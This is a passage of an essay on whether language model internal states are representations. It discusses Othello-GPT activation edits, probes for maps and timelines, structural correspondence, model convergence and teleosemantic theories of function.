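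Baker and colleagues distinguish between information that a state carries, information that is useful, and information that is actually used. A rat searching a maze for food may have an internal state that carries information about the texture of the walls. That information doesn't help the rat find food, though it might help it find a place to climb out. Information can also be useful and easy to read, yet have no effect on what the animal does. Information that is used need not affect behaviour immediately, because a state can change a memory that guides behaviour later.

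An effect on the output is not enough either. A unit that fires for horses might make the network more confident in whatever answer it was about to give. Disabling the unit would then change the output, but for reasons that have nothing to do with horses. The network uses the state in the relevant sense only if the behaviour of a later part depends on the state because of the information the state carries. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has a similar requirement. He describes representations as internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes, in the service of some task. Causal influence is also central to Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, in which a language model's outputs get their meaning from the internal states that help produce them.

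### Changing a state on purpose

To test whether a network uses its internal state, a researcher changes the state, keeps the input the same and compares the outputs. The earlier example of a layer with two units shows the steps. Horses produced the activations (2, 1) or (1, 0), cows produced (1, 2) or (0, 1), and the first activation minus the second was 1 for horses and −1 for cows.

1. Find a direction that carries the information. Here it is (1, −1).
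2. Move the state along that direction. Subtracting (1, −1) from a horse's (2, 1) gives (1, 2), which is one of the cow values.
3. Work out what the network should output if the new state means "cow". A classifier should answer "cow", even though the photograph still shows a horse.
4. Run the later layers on the altered state and compare their output with this prediction.
5. Make a control change of the same size in a direction that should not matter. Subtracting (1, 1) from (2, 1) gives (1, 0), which is still a horse value, so the answer should still be "horse".

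Now suppose the network's task is to separate close-up photographs from distant ones. Its later layers depend only on the sum of the two activations, which is 3 for a close-up and 1 for a distant shot. Changing (2, 1) to (1, 2) leaves the sum at 3, so the output stays the same. A probe for animals would still be right every time on this layer, but the network doesn't use the information the probe finds.

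In a real network, a change meant for one property can easily affect others. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that in a convincing test, the change should alter what every plausible probe for the property predicts and leave probes for other properties almost unaffected. Harding uses successful probes as stand-ins for the network's later layers because researchers rarely know how those layers read a property. In Harding's example, the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT then gives the two verbs about the same probability. This could be because BERT used that information, but the change might also have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject,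 which would explain the result just as well.

The output must also change in a way that fits the content. If a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, removing the information about number should make the two about equally likely. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1% after the removal, it may be doing worse at its task, but this isn't evidence that it used information about number. Harding suggests deciding how much accidental damage to tolerate by comparing the removal with random changes that move the activations equally far.

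### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The board game Othello suits this method because its rules determine exactly what effect altering a state should have. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

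In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves before it. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and the input did not show how the squares are arranged on the board. They trained one version on four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version, 0.01% for the random-game version and 93.29% for an untrained copy.

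Memorising whole games could not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another version on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

The probes mentioned earlier, which classified squares as black, white or empty, were wrong only 1.7% of the time. They had an extra layer and were applied to the network trained on random games. On an untrained network, such probes were wrong about 26% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time even on the trained network, only a little better than the 26.7% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a non-linear form.

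To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations, but not the weights, by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to the other colour. Suppose a row contains an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then one of the player's own. Moving to the empty square is legal because it traps the middle disc. If the edit changes the middle disc to the player's colour, the move no longer traps anything in that row, and a network that uses this information should stop predicting the move unless another line makes it legal.

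If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it. The average over 1,000 positions was 0.12 errors. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The unedited network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the same altered boards.

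Li and colleagues ran another 1,000 tests with altered boards that no legal game could produce. Editing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. These tests are especially informative because such boards could not have appeared in training. The network's later layers seem to have applied something close to the rules to whatever board the edited activations encoded.

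These tests compared each edit with no edit, rather than with a random edit of the same size. That matters less here than usual, because a random edit could easily spoil the network's predictions but is very unlikely to produce an almost perfect list of the legal moves on a different board. Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time and measured the effect on the network's top predicted move. In the random-game version, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal, so edits to other squares served as a kind of control.

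### From black and white to mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the random-game version and found that it encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or to the opponent. They called these labels "mine" and "yours". A disc's colour then depends on two things at once. Write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and write +1 when the current player is Black and −1 when it is White. With +1 standing for a black disc and −1 for a white one:

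colour = ownership × turn

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of ownership and turn can reproduce their product. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 74% of the time, because a little under half the squares are empty on average. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached 75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6%. They also found some attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others that attended only to the opponent's, which suggests that the network computes the board in these terms.

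The new labels made editing the network's state much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the current player's by adding the vector for "mine" at each layer, with no gradient descent. They could also remove a disc by adding the vector for "empty". The "mine" vector makes a disc black on Black's turn and white on White's, which suggests that the state represents "mine" rather than "black".

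| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit in the second half of the game (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

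A failed probe may only show that the researcher tested for the wrong property. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of squared distance. They suggest that which feature is natural may depend on the observer. But how the network uses the neuron gives some reason to choose. Newton's law contains the squared distance, so if later layers calculate the force directly from the neuron's value, squared distance is the better description of what they receive.

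### Effects that the intact network may lack

An intervention shows what an altered network does, which may differ from what the intact network does. Suppose the first activation in the two-unit layer never exceeds 2 without intervention, and some later unit responds only when that activation exceeds 3. Adding (2, −2) to the activations for a photograph of a horse, (2, 1), gives (4, −1). This switches the later unit on and may produce an output that no photograph could produce. The researcher would have found a real causal connection that plays no part in the network's normal operation.

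Harding raises this risk and adds that the distortion can grow as it passes through many layers. The opposite risk is that back-up mechanisms in the network cancel the effect of a change, so that a state the network normally uses appears to do nothing.

Othello-GPT shows signs of such correction. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, they changed a disc's colour at one layer and the next layer changed it back. The change lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers, and editing five layers in a row worked best. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers may still reach the later ones, or that the network may repair its computation after an edit.

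The edited network is therefore in an unusual condition, because the edits maintain a false board that its layers would otherwise correct. It is hard to see how the edits could produce the legal moves for that board if the intact network had no process for getting from boards to moves. But they could make the intact network seem to rely on that process more than it does.

This concern is most serious late in the game. From about the thirtieth move, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer of the network than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler method may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and a larger share of those are legal moves. Yet editing the network's board state changed its predictions in these positions too (last row of the table). The board state can therefore control the output, but the network may not have needed it. One could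 test this by removing the information about the board and checking whether the predicted moves stay legal. If they did, that would suggest the network has another way to find legal moves, though it might still normally use the board state.

Researchers can avoid unnatural activations by replacing a state with one that the network produced for a different input, such as the same sentence with a plural subject. Harding points out that the two inputs must differ only in the property of interest, which is hard to arrange outside simple sentences. Harding adds that the researcher must assume the network represented the second input correctly, which may be part of what the test is supposed to establish.

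### Larger models

Othello-GPT is a small network trained on one game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Yuan and Søgaard report up to 99% accuracy for all seven in what they call unsupervised grounding, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. The original result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one network. These findings are evidence about what information the models contain, but showing that each model uses it would require edits like those made to Othello-GPT.

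Researchers have also intervened on commercial language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a direction that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The direction was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present in the input, which is evidence against the direction representing something broader, such as bridges or famous landmarks in general. When researchers amplified the direction, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, for example by naming it when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

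Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge direction is weaker evidence of use than the Othello edits. It makes the model produce text about the bridge, but amplifying a state that merely triggered the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" would do the same. Strong amplification can also push activations outside their normal range. A more demanding test would be to replace the state with the one for the Brooklyn Bridge and see whether the model then gives New York as the bridge's city.

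Researchers often find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Beckmann and Queloz report that these directions sometimes fail to generalise, split one feature into several or reflect statistical artefacts. So a direction may not be a unit the model itself uses, even if changing it has an effect.

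The correct altered output is also harder to specify for a large language model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) notes that the high-level algorithm that would connect a model's beliefs to its outputs is unknown. In Othello, the rules specify how the output should depend on the board, which is a large part of why the Othello results are so clear.

### Harding's three conditions

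Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

The board state in Othello-GPT meets the condition of information, because simple probes recover it almost perfectly from the trained network but not from an untrained one.

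It also plausibly meets the condition of use, although the experiments differ from Harding's test, which involves reducing the information about a property and checking whether performance gets worse. The Othello researchers replaced the information instead, so they could predict particular new moves. If their edits had badly disturbed the information about other squares, more wrong moves should have appeared on the network's lists. This check is only partial, because it can't detect damage to information about squares that didn't affect which moves were legal.

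Misrepresentation is less certain. Harding's test for it starts from a mistake the network makes without intervention. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the state to encode a noun instead. If BERT then accepts the sentence, its original state misrepresented the word.

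The Othello edits instead changed the network's state from a true board to a false one. They show that the network can select moves as though a disc were the other colour, which is arguably enough for misrepresentation "in principle". They don't show that the network's own illegal moves come from errors about the board. The championship version makes many more illegal moves, so it would be a good place to test this. A researcher could take the positions where it makes them, correct the state for every square where the probe gives the wrong colour, and see whether the illegal move disappears.

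Even a successful correction would depend on a standard for which outputs are better. Harding sets that standard by stipulating the task, to avoid having to settle whether a network has content independent of its interpreters. Applying the test to the horse unit would therefore again require deciding whether answering "horse" to a cow at night is a mistake. For Othello-GPT, predicting a legal move is a natural task because training rewarded it. Harding's conditions also leave open whether the state is about a board or only about the list of moves. Harding presents them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete theory.

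### The causal mediator objection

Theories like Fodor's require that representations help cause behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein count intervention experiments as evidence that language models meet this requirement. The neuroscientist John Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey, writing about the brain, doubt that evidence of this general kind is enough to show that a state is a representation. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise their argument, one can explain and predict just as much by calling a neural state a "causal mediator" as by calling it a representation.

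An electric doorbell shows why the objection is serious. The current carries information about whether someone is pressing the button. The bell depends on the current, so cutting the wire silences it. A short circuit can make it ring when nobody is there. The current seems to pass versions of all three of Harding's tests, yet an electrician can explain everything the doorbell does without supposing that the current is about visitors. The same might be true of the activations in Othello-GPT, which depend on earlier moves and affect later predictions.

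Ramsey made an earlier form of this argument in a 2007 book. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, reports Ramsey's view that many things cognitive scientists call representations are more like receptors or causal mediators. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* argues similarly, accepting that representations exist at higher levels of cognition but rejecting the usual evidence that neural states are among them. Krakauer also argues that most intelligent behaviour involves no representation, since an arctic fox can survive without worrying about what ice is. He reserves the term for what makes deliberate thought possible. This requirement is much stronger than the one at issue here, and would also exclude the edge detectors in the visual cortex.

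Some replies defend only the practice of talking about representations. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that such talk lets neuroscientists justify focusing on a distant cause, such as a face, and ignoring the many steps between it and the neuron. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, respond that philosophers still dispute the arguments for not counting mere causal detectors as representations, and that scientists should not abandon lines of research because of those arguments. These may be good reasons to keep the word "representation", but it can be convenient even if the states have no content.

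A better reply starts from the evidence Krakauer and Ramsey ask for, about how higher-level computations use the state. The current in a doorbell has the same effect every time, whereas changing one disc from "yours" to "mine" in Othello-GPT can make a move legal, make another illegal or change nothing, depending on the squares around it. The researchers could predict the effect only by treating the activations as encoding a board and applying the rules of the game to it. If they had known only that the activations mediate between input and output, they could not have predicted which moves to expect on a board that no game could reach.

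A complete calculation from the weights and activations would predict the same moves, as Krakauer and Ramsey could answer, but it would not explain why those moves are usually legal. Legality depends on the position in the game, and the network usually chooses legal moves because its internal state matches that position and its later layers use the match. Shea has this kind of explanation in mind. A sceptic can accept that the state matches the position and plays this causal role, and still refuse to call this representation. Interventions cannot settle the remaining disagreement, which is about whether serving a task adds a genuine standard of correctness.

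The reply also works less well for the horse unit. If the unit only raises the probability of the label "horse", its role is much closer to that of the current in the doorbell.

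## Testing whether a match of structure gives content

A street map represents a city partly because relations on the map match relations on the ground. If the station is between the river and the cathedral on the map, it is between them in the city, so a visitor can plan a route without having seen the streets. On structural accounts of content, internal states can represent things in a similar way. A single unit that responds to horses has hardly any structure to compare with the world, but a language model produces a different activation vector for each of thousands of place names, and those vectors might be arranged like the places.

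Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, defines a structural correspondence as a mapping that preserves relations. Suppose the mapping f pairs each internal state with something outside the system. It preserves relations if, for every pair of states a and b:

a and b stand in the internal relation R exactly when f(a) and f(b) stand in the external relation S

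R and S can be relations of different kinds. In the rat's hippocampus, for example, each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to have strong excitatory connections. The strength of the connection between two cells therefore corresponds to the closeness of their locations. In some models of route planning, the brain uses this network to find a short path before the rat moves.

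### Why a match is easy to find

Suppose a layer has four units, and each responds to one city name. "Lisbon" produces the activations (1, 0, 0, 0), "Paris" (0, 1, 0, 0), "Vienna" (0, 0, 1, 0) and "Kyiv" (0, 0, 0, 1). These activations tell the names apart but contain nothing about where the cities are, since each point is equally far from the other three. Yet a researcher who calls the four activations a, b, c and d can write:

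longitude = −9a + 2b + 16c + 31d

The formula gives −9, 2, 16 and 31, which are the four longitudes to the nearest degree. The researcher has found a direction in activation space along which the cities lie in order from west to east, with the right spacing. If the researcher replaced the four coefficients with the ages of four siblings, the formula would match those ages just as perfectly. In general, if a layer has n units, a linear formula can produce any numbers the researcher chooses for almost any set of n inputs.

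Testing the formula on new cities removes much of this freedom. "Madrid" activates none of the four units, so the formula puts it at longitude 0 wherever it really is. But even a structure that passes such a test will usually match several things at once. Cities arranged by longitude are also arranged by when the sun is highest there, so we can't tell from the arrangement alone which of the two it represents.

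A structural theory must also explain how a representation can be wrong. A map that mistakenly swaps two streets in a real city perfectly matches an imaginary city where those streets are swapped. If a map represented whatever it matched best, it would never be wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, and the theory needs something besides the match to determine which city the map is supposed to fit.

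### Using the match

According to Shea, the system must exploit the correspondence, and this must explain why the system succeeds at its task. Williams divides this condition into two questions.

The first question is whether later processing is sensitive to the internal relation. Shea gives the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Some pairing of neurons with objects would make the differences in colour match a relation among the objects, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. The second question is whether success depends on the match. Distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used those distances, the asteroids would not help explain how it catches flies.

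Researchers can answer the first question by intervening on relations between states. Williams discusses an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick examined how language models name capital cities. At certain layers, the models added a particular vector to the activations, which changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector favoured "Beijing" when the prompt was about China and "Mogadishu" when it was about Somalia. The difference between a country's vector and its capital's vector therefore seems to affect the output. But the addition had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only moved the capital up the list of likely answers.

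The second question is harder to answer for a model that only takes in and puts out text. A rat's success depends on where things are, but such a model seems to have no task in which the position of a city could matter. Williams regards this as a version of the worry behind Bender and Koller's octopus. It is a problem for structural accounts too, even though they don't require the model to have had contact with cities.

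Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict the likely next word, because most people still write "Warsaw". Williams would decide which task the model has by asking which successes training reinforced. This approach depends on Shea's account of functions.

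Even a model whose only task is predicting text might exploit a match with the world. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capitals and then adjust its answer towards a likely mistake. It could instead rely entirely on which names tend to occur together. Williams proposes a test for cases where the true capitals and the word statistics differ, as they would if writers mentioned Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. A researcher would adjust the model's activations to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely and, in a separate trial, to match the word statistics more closely. The adjustment that improved the model's predictions more would indicate which match the model exploits.

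Chen and colleagues published the nearest existing experiment in 2023, and Williams also discusses it. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models, then pushed the activations for each city away from the values for its true position. The models became much worse at naming the country each city was in. Pushing the activations towards the true position helped only slightly. The results suggest that the models use the directions the probes found, but Chen and colleagues did not test a rival match with word statistics. They also scored the models' answers by whether they were true, which Williams considers the wrong standard for models that had only learned to predict text.

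### Maps and timelines in language models

The best-known evidence for a map inside a language model comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They compiled six sets of names: places in the world, the United States and New York City, historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. The world set contained 39,585 places and the historical set 37,539 people. They ran each name through models from the Llama-2 family, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict the place's coordinates or the date. They scored the probes on names held out from the probes' training, using R²:

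R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Probes of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 0.91 for places in the world, 0.84 for the year a historical figure died and 0.36 for places in New York. Probes with an extra layer did little better.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out a weakness in this evidence. A model might have a separate direction for each country but no map. A probe could then supply the geography by multiplying each country's direction by that country's average latitude, just as the formula above multiplied each city's unit by its longitude. To test this, they trained probes with one country held out at a time. For each place in that country, they counted the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true position than it put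 the place itself. This share averaged 16% for the largest model, compared with 7% when the probe had trained on other places in the country and 50% by chance. The probe tended to put the held-out country in the right direction but not at the right distance. They called this weak evidence that the model had learned the features explicitly.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also reports a neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing its activity at different values changed the decade the model gave for a famous work. This shows that the neuron affects answers about dates, but not that the model uses the relations among many dates as a timeline.

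Later work has made the maps look less impressive. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied the same kind of probe to vectors made without processing the name in context. Some were word vectors, which summarise the words that each word tends to occur with. Others were entity vectors, which do the same for individual Wikipedia articles, so places with the same name have different vectors. The comparison covered 5,984 held-out places.

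| Vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

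Barenholtz found that knowing only a place's country is enough for a very high score. Guessing the average position for the true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the models. The last column of the table is therefore better evidence of whether a model has a map, and even Llama-2 does poorly there. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average.

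But Llama-2's activations contain information about location beyond which country a place is in. Barenholtz removed everything that a linear formula could predict from country membership and trained a new probe on the remainder. This probe still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The language models also had lower median errors than the entity vectors. Pythia's was less than half as large, although the R² scores were about the same.

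Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures what a model adds by comparing a probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what simple features of the input can already predict, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small models trained to combine the results of simulated studies. On a different kind of data, one probe's score for the largest model fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share recovered was 78% before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that the model's states had become less informative. For place names, Barenholtz treats the scores of the word vectors as a floor of this kind.

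Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how writing could produce a map. They assume that how often two place names occur near each other depends on how common each name is and how far apart the places are:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

Here P(i, j) is the probability that the names occur together, P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities, and C is some function of distance. They prove that word vectors learned from such statistics vary in waves along the underlying dimension, so a linear probe can recover positions from them. By the same reasoning, the months form a circle, because December occurs with January about as often as January does with February. Models trained on Wikipedia and large language models both show the predicted shapes.

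A model that matched the statistics of text perfectly would also match much of geography. This supports the structural account in one respect, since it explains how a system that never encounters a city could get information about how cities are arranged. But the match is also weak evidence that a model represents cities, because it would exist even if the model used only the arrangement of the words.

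### A model that predicted orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accurate prediction requires the structure that scientists use to explain the same data. The researchers simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and recorded their positions at regular intervals. They then trained a model with a language-model architecture and 109 million parameters to predict the next position, using 10 million of these sequences (20 billion tokens). Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999.

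Under Newton's laws, how the planets move next depends on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model organised around these quantities should use them when it learns a new task from a few examples. They trained the model further on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers were simple functions of the quantities. The model often gave similar answers for systems in very different conditions and different answers for systems in similar conditions.

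They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. With 1% of the true forces as training data, its predictions for our own solar system were poor. Next they trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample.

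This is good evidence that the model did not rely on one general law of force, but its states may still have matched something about the orbits. The simulation left out the pull of planets on each other, so each planet followed an ellipse around its sun. A model could predict the rest of an ellipse from the part it had seen, as Kepler could before Newton, without calculating any force. The test also measured how the model learned new tasks, which is only indirect evidence about the states it used for its original predictions.

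Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the reason. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the model had to learn which tokens stood for nearby positions. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens' vectors with an R² of about 0.86, too inaccurate to calculate distances reliably.

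They then trained new models on simpler simulated orbits, giving them the coordinates as plain numbers and adding some noise to make the predictions stable. What probes could recover from these models depended on how many past positions each prediction could use:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

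Two positions are enough to work out a planet's acceleration, while a hundred show the shape of its orbit. The models with the longer record also predicted more accurately. Acceleration and orbital shape are both real features of the orbits, so the failure to find Newton's law in the original model may be partly due to looking for the wrong structure.

Since these are probe results, they don't establish that the models used either structure. A researcher could change the activations that encode the length of the ellipse and check whether the predicted positions follow the new ellipse. If they did, and a less accurate ellipse made the original predictions worse, the model would come close to meeting Shea's condition.

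Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on Othello. After further training to output the board, the models often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. Training on legal moves had apparently preserved only the differences between boards that mattered for those moves.

### Agreement between models

If many different models develop the same internal structure, that structure may come from the world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal structures converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text.

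Models with different numbers of units have activations that a researcher can't compare directly. Huh and colleagues therefore compared the similarities that each model assigns to pairs of inputs. A table of these similarities is called a kernel:

K(i, j) = similarity between the model's activations for inputs i and j

Two models are aligned to the extent that their kernels match. Suppose an image model receives photographs of a horse, a donkey and an airplane, and a language model receives their captions. If both models give the horse and donkey similar activations and the airplane a very different one, their kernels match. Huh and colleagues found that this alignment increases as models get larger and better.

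Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size alone can raise the similarity score in two ways. With a fixed number of inputs, two unrelated sets of activations score higher on some common measures when the models have more units. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 such pairs, so the best match can score high by chance.

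To correct for both effects, they shuffled the inputs so that each image was paired with the wrong caption, then searched all the layers again for the best score. Repeating this many times gave a threshold that chance would exceed only 5% of the time. They set scores below the threshold to zero and rescaled the rest:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. One standard measure of kernel alignment had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For a measure of local agreement, which counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry,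 and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that this comparison mixed up two differences, one in scale and one in whether distances count. The local measure depends only on which inputs are related, while the global measures also depend on how similar they are, so the researchers built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, then counted how many links two models shared. This agreement also survived the correction and generally grew with the models' ability. When they required the distances to match as well, agreement fell sharply at both scales, with only about 6% of it remaining at a moderately strict setting. The models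 therefore seem to agree on which inputs are connected but not on how far apart they are.

That is a substantial finding, and accidents of size don't explain it. It is less clear that reality explains it. Two language models could agree because they learned from similar text, but that explanation is weaker when a language model agrees with a model that learned only from images. Their common source could plausibly be the world that the photographs show and the captions describe.

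Landau and Keren argue that even when two models' kernels agree, this does not show what either model represents. Kernels record how activations vary with inputs, and many things that a state might represent can vary with the same inputs. They accept that the models may share useful structure, but deny that this shows the models represent the structure of reality. Showing that would require identifying the states that carry content and what they contribute to success and failure at particular tasks. They also question whether it makes sense to ask what a state represents without reference to any task.

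For example, if two image networks each had a unit like the horse unit, their kernels could match perfectly whether or not the units' responses to cows at night were mistakes.

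## Deciding whether training gives a state a function

According to teleosemantic theories, a state's function determines its content. The idea of function here comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping, not by thumping. An effect that explains a trait's existence in this way is the trait's selected function.

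A trait can have a function that it can't perform. A malformed heart still has the function of pumping blood, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. The horse unit needs a standard of this kind, one it can fail to meet regardless of how a researcher labels it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the standard is purely descriptive, so calling a heart defective doesn't imply that anyone ought to repair it.

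Functions also differ from accidental effects. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives the example of a nose, which helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, though holding up glasses isn't why noses exist. Similarly, if training kept the horse unit's response because it registered horses, its response to a cow at night is an accident, however regularly it happens. On this view, a state can have the function of signalling predators even if it is right only one time in twenty. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a state for detecting predators may work best if it gives many false alarms, because a single miss can be fatal.

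The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave the best-known definition of such functions in 1984. As Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, sets it out, a trait has the function F, roughly, if:

1. some of the trait's ancestors did F;
2. those ancestors had a distinctive character that helped cause F, so that things with this character did F more often than rivals without it;
3. this connection helps explain why the trait exists now.

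### Content from use and content from causes

To get from a state's function to its content, Millikan looks at whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped past beavers only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. In general, a state's consumers exist because using such states brought some benefit in the past, and the state's content is the condition that had to hold for that use to bring the benefit.

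Karen Neander instead looks at what causes a state. Selection favoured visual systems that entered a certain state in response to red things, so on her theory that state means red. The content must be something the system could respond to, because selection can't favour a sensitivity that no earlier system had.

A story by Paul Pietroski, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, shows how Millikan's and Neander's theories differ. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state caused by red things. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads because the climbers escape them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, since only the absence of snorf made the climb useful. On Neander's theory, it means red. Pietroski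 thought Millikan's result was wrong, because a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result. She replies that a state need not represent what causes it. Otherwise, she argues, no animal could represent food as nourishing, because being nourishing is not a visible property.

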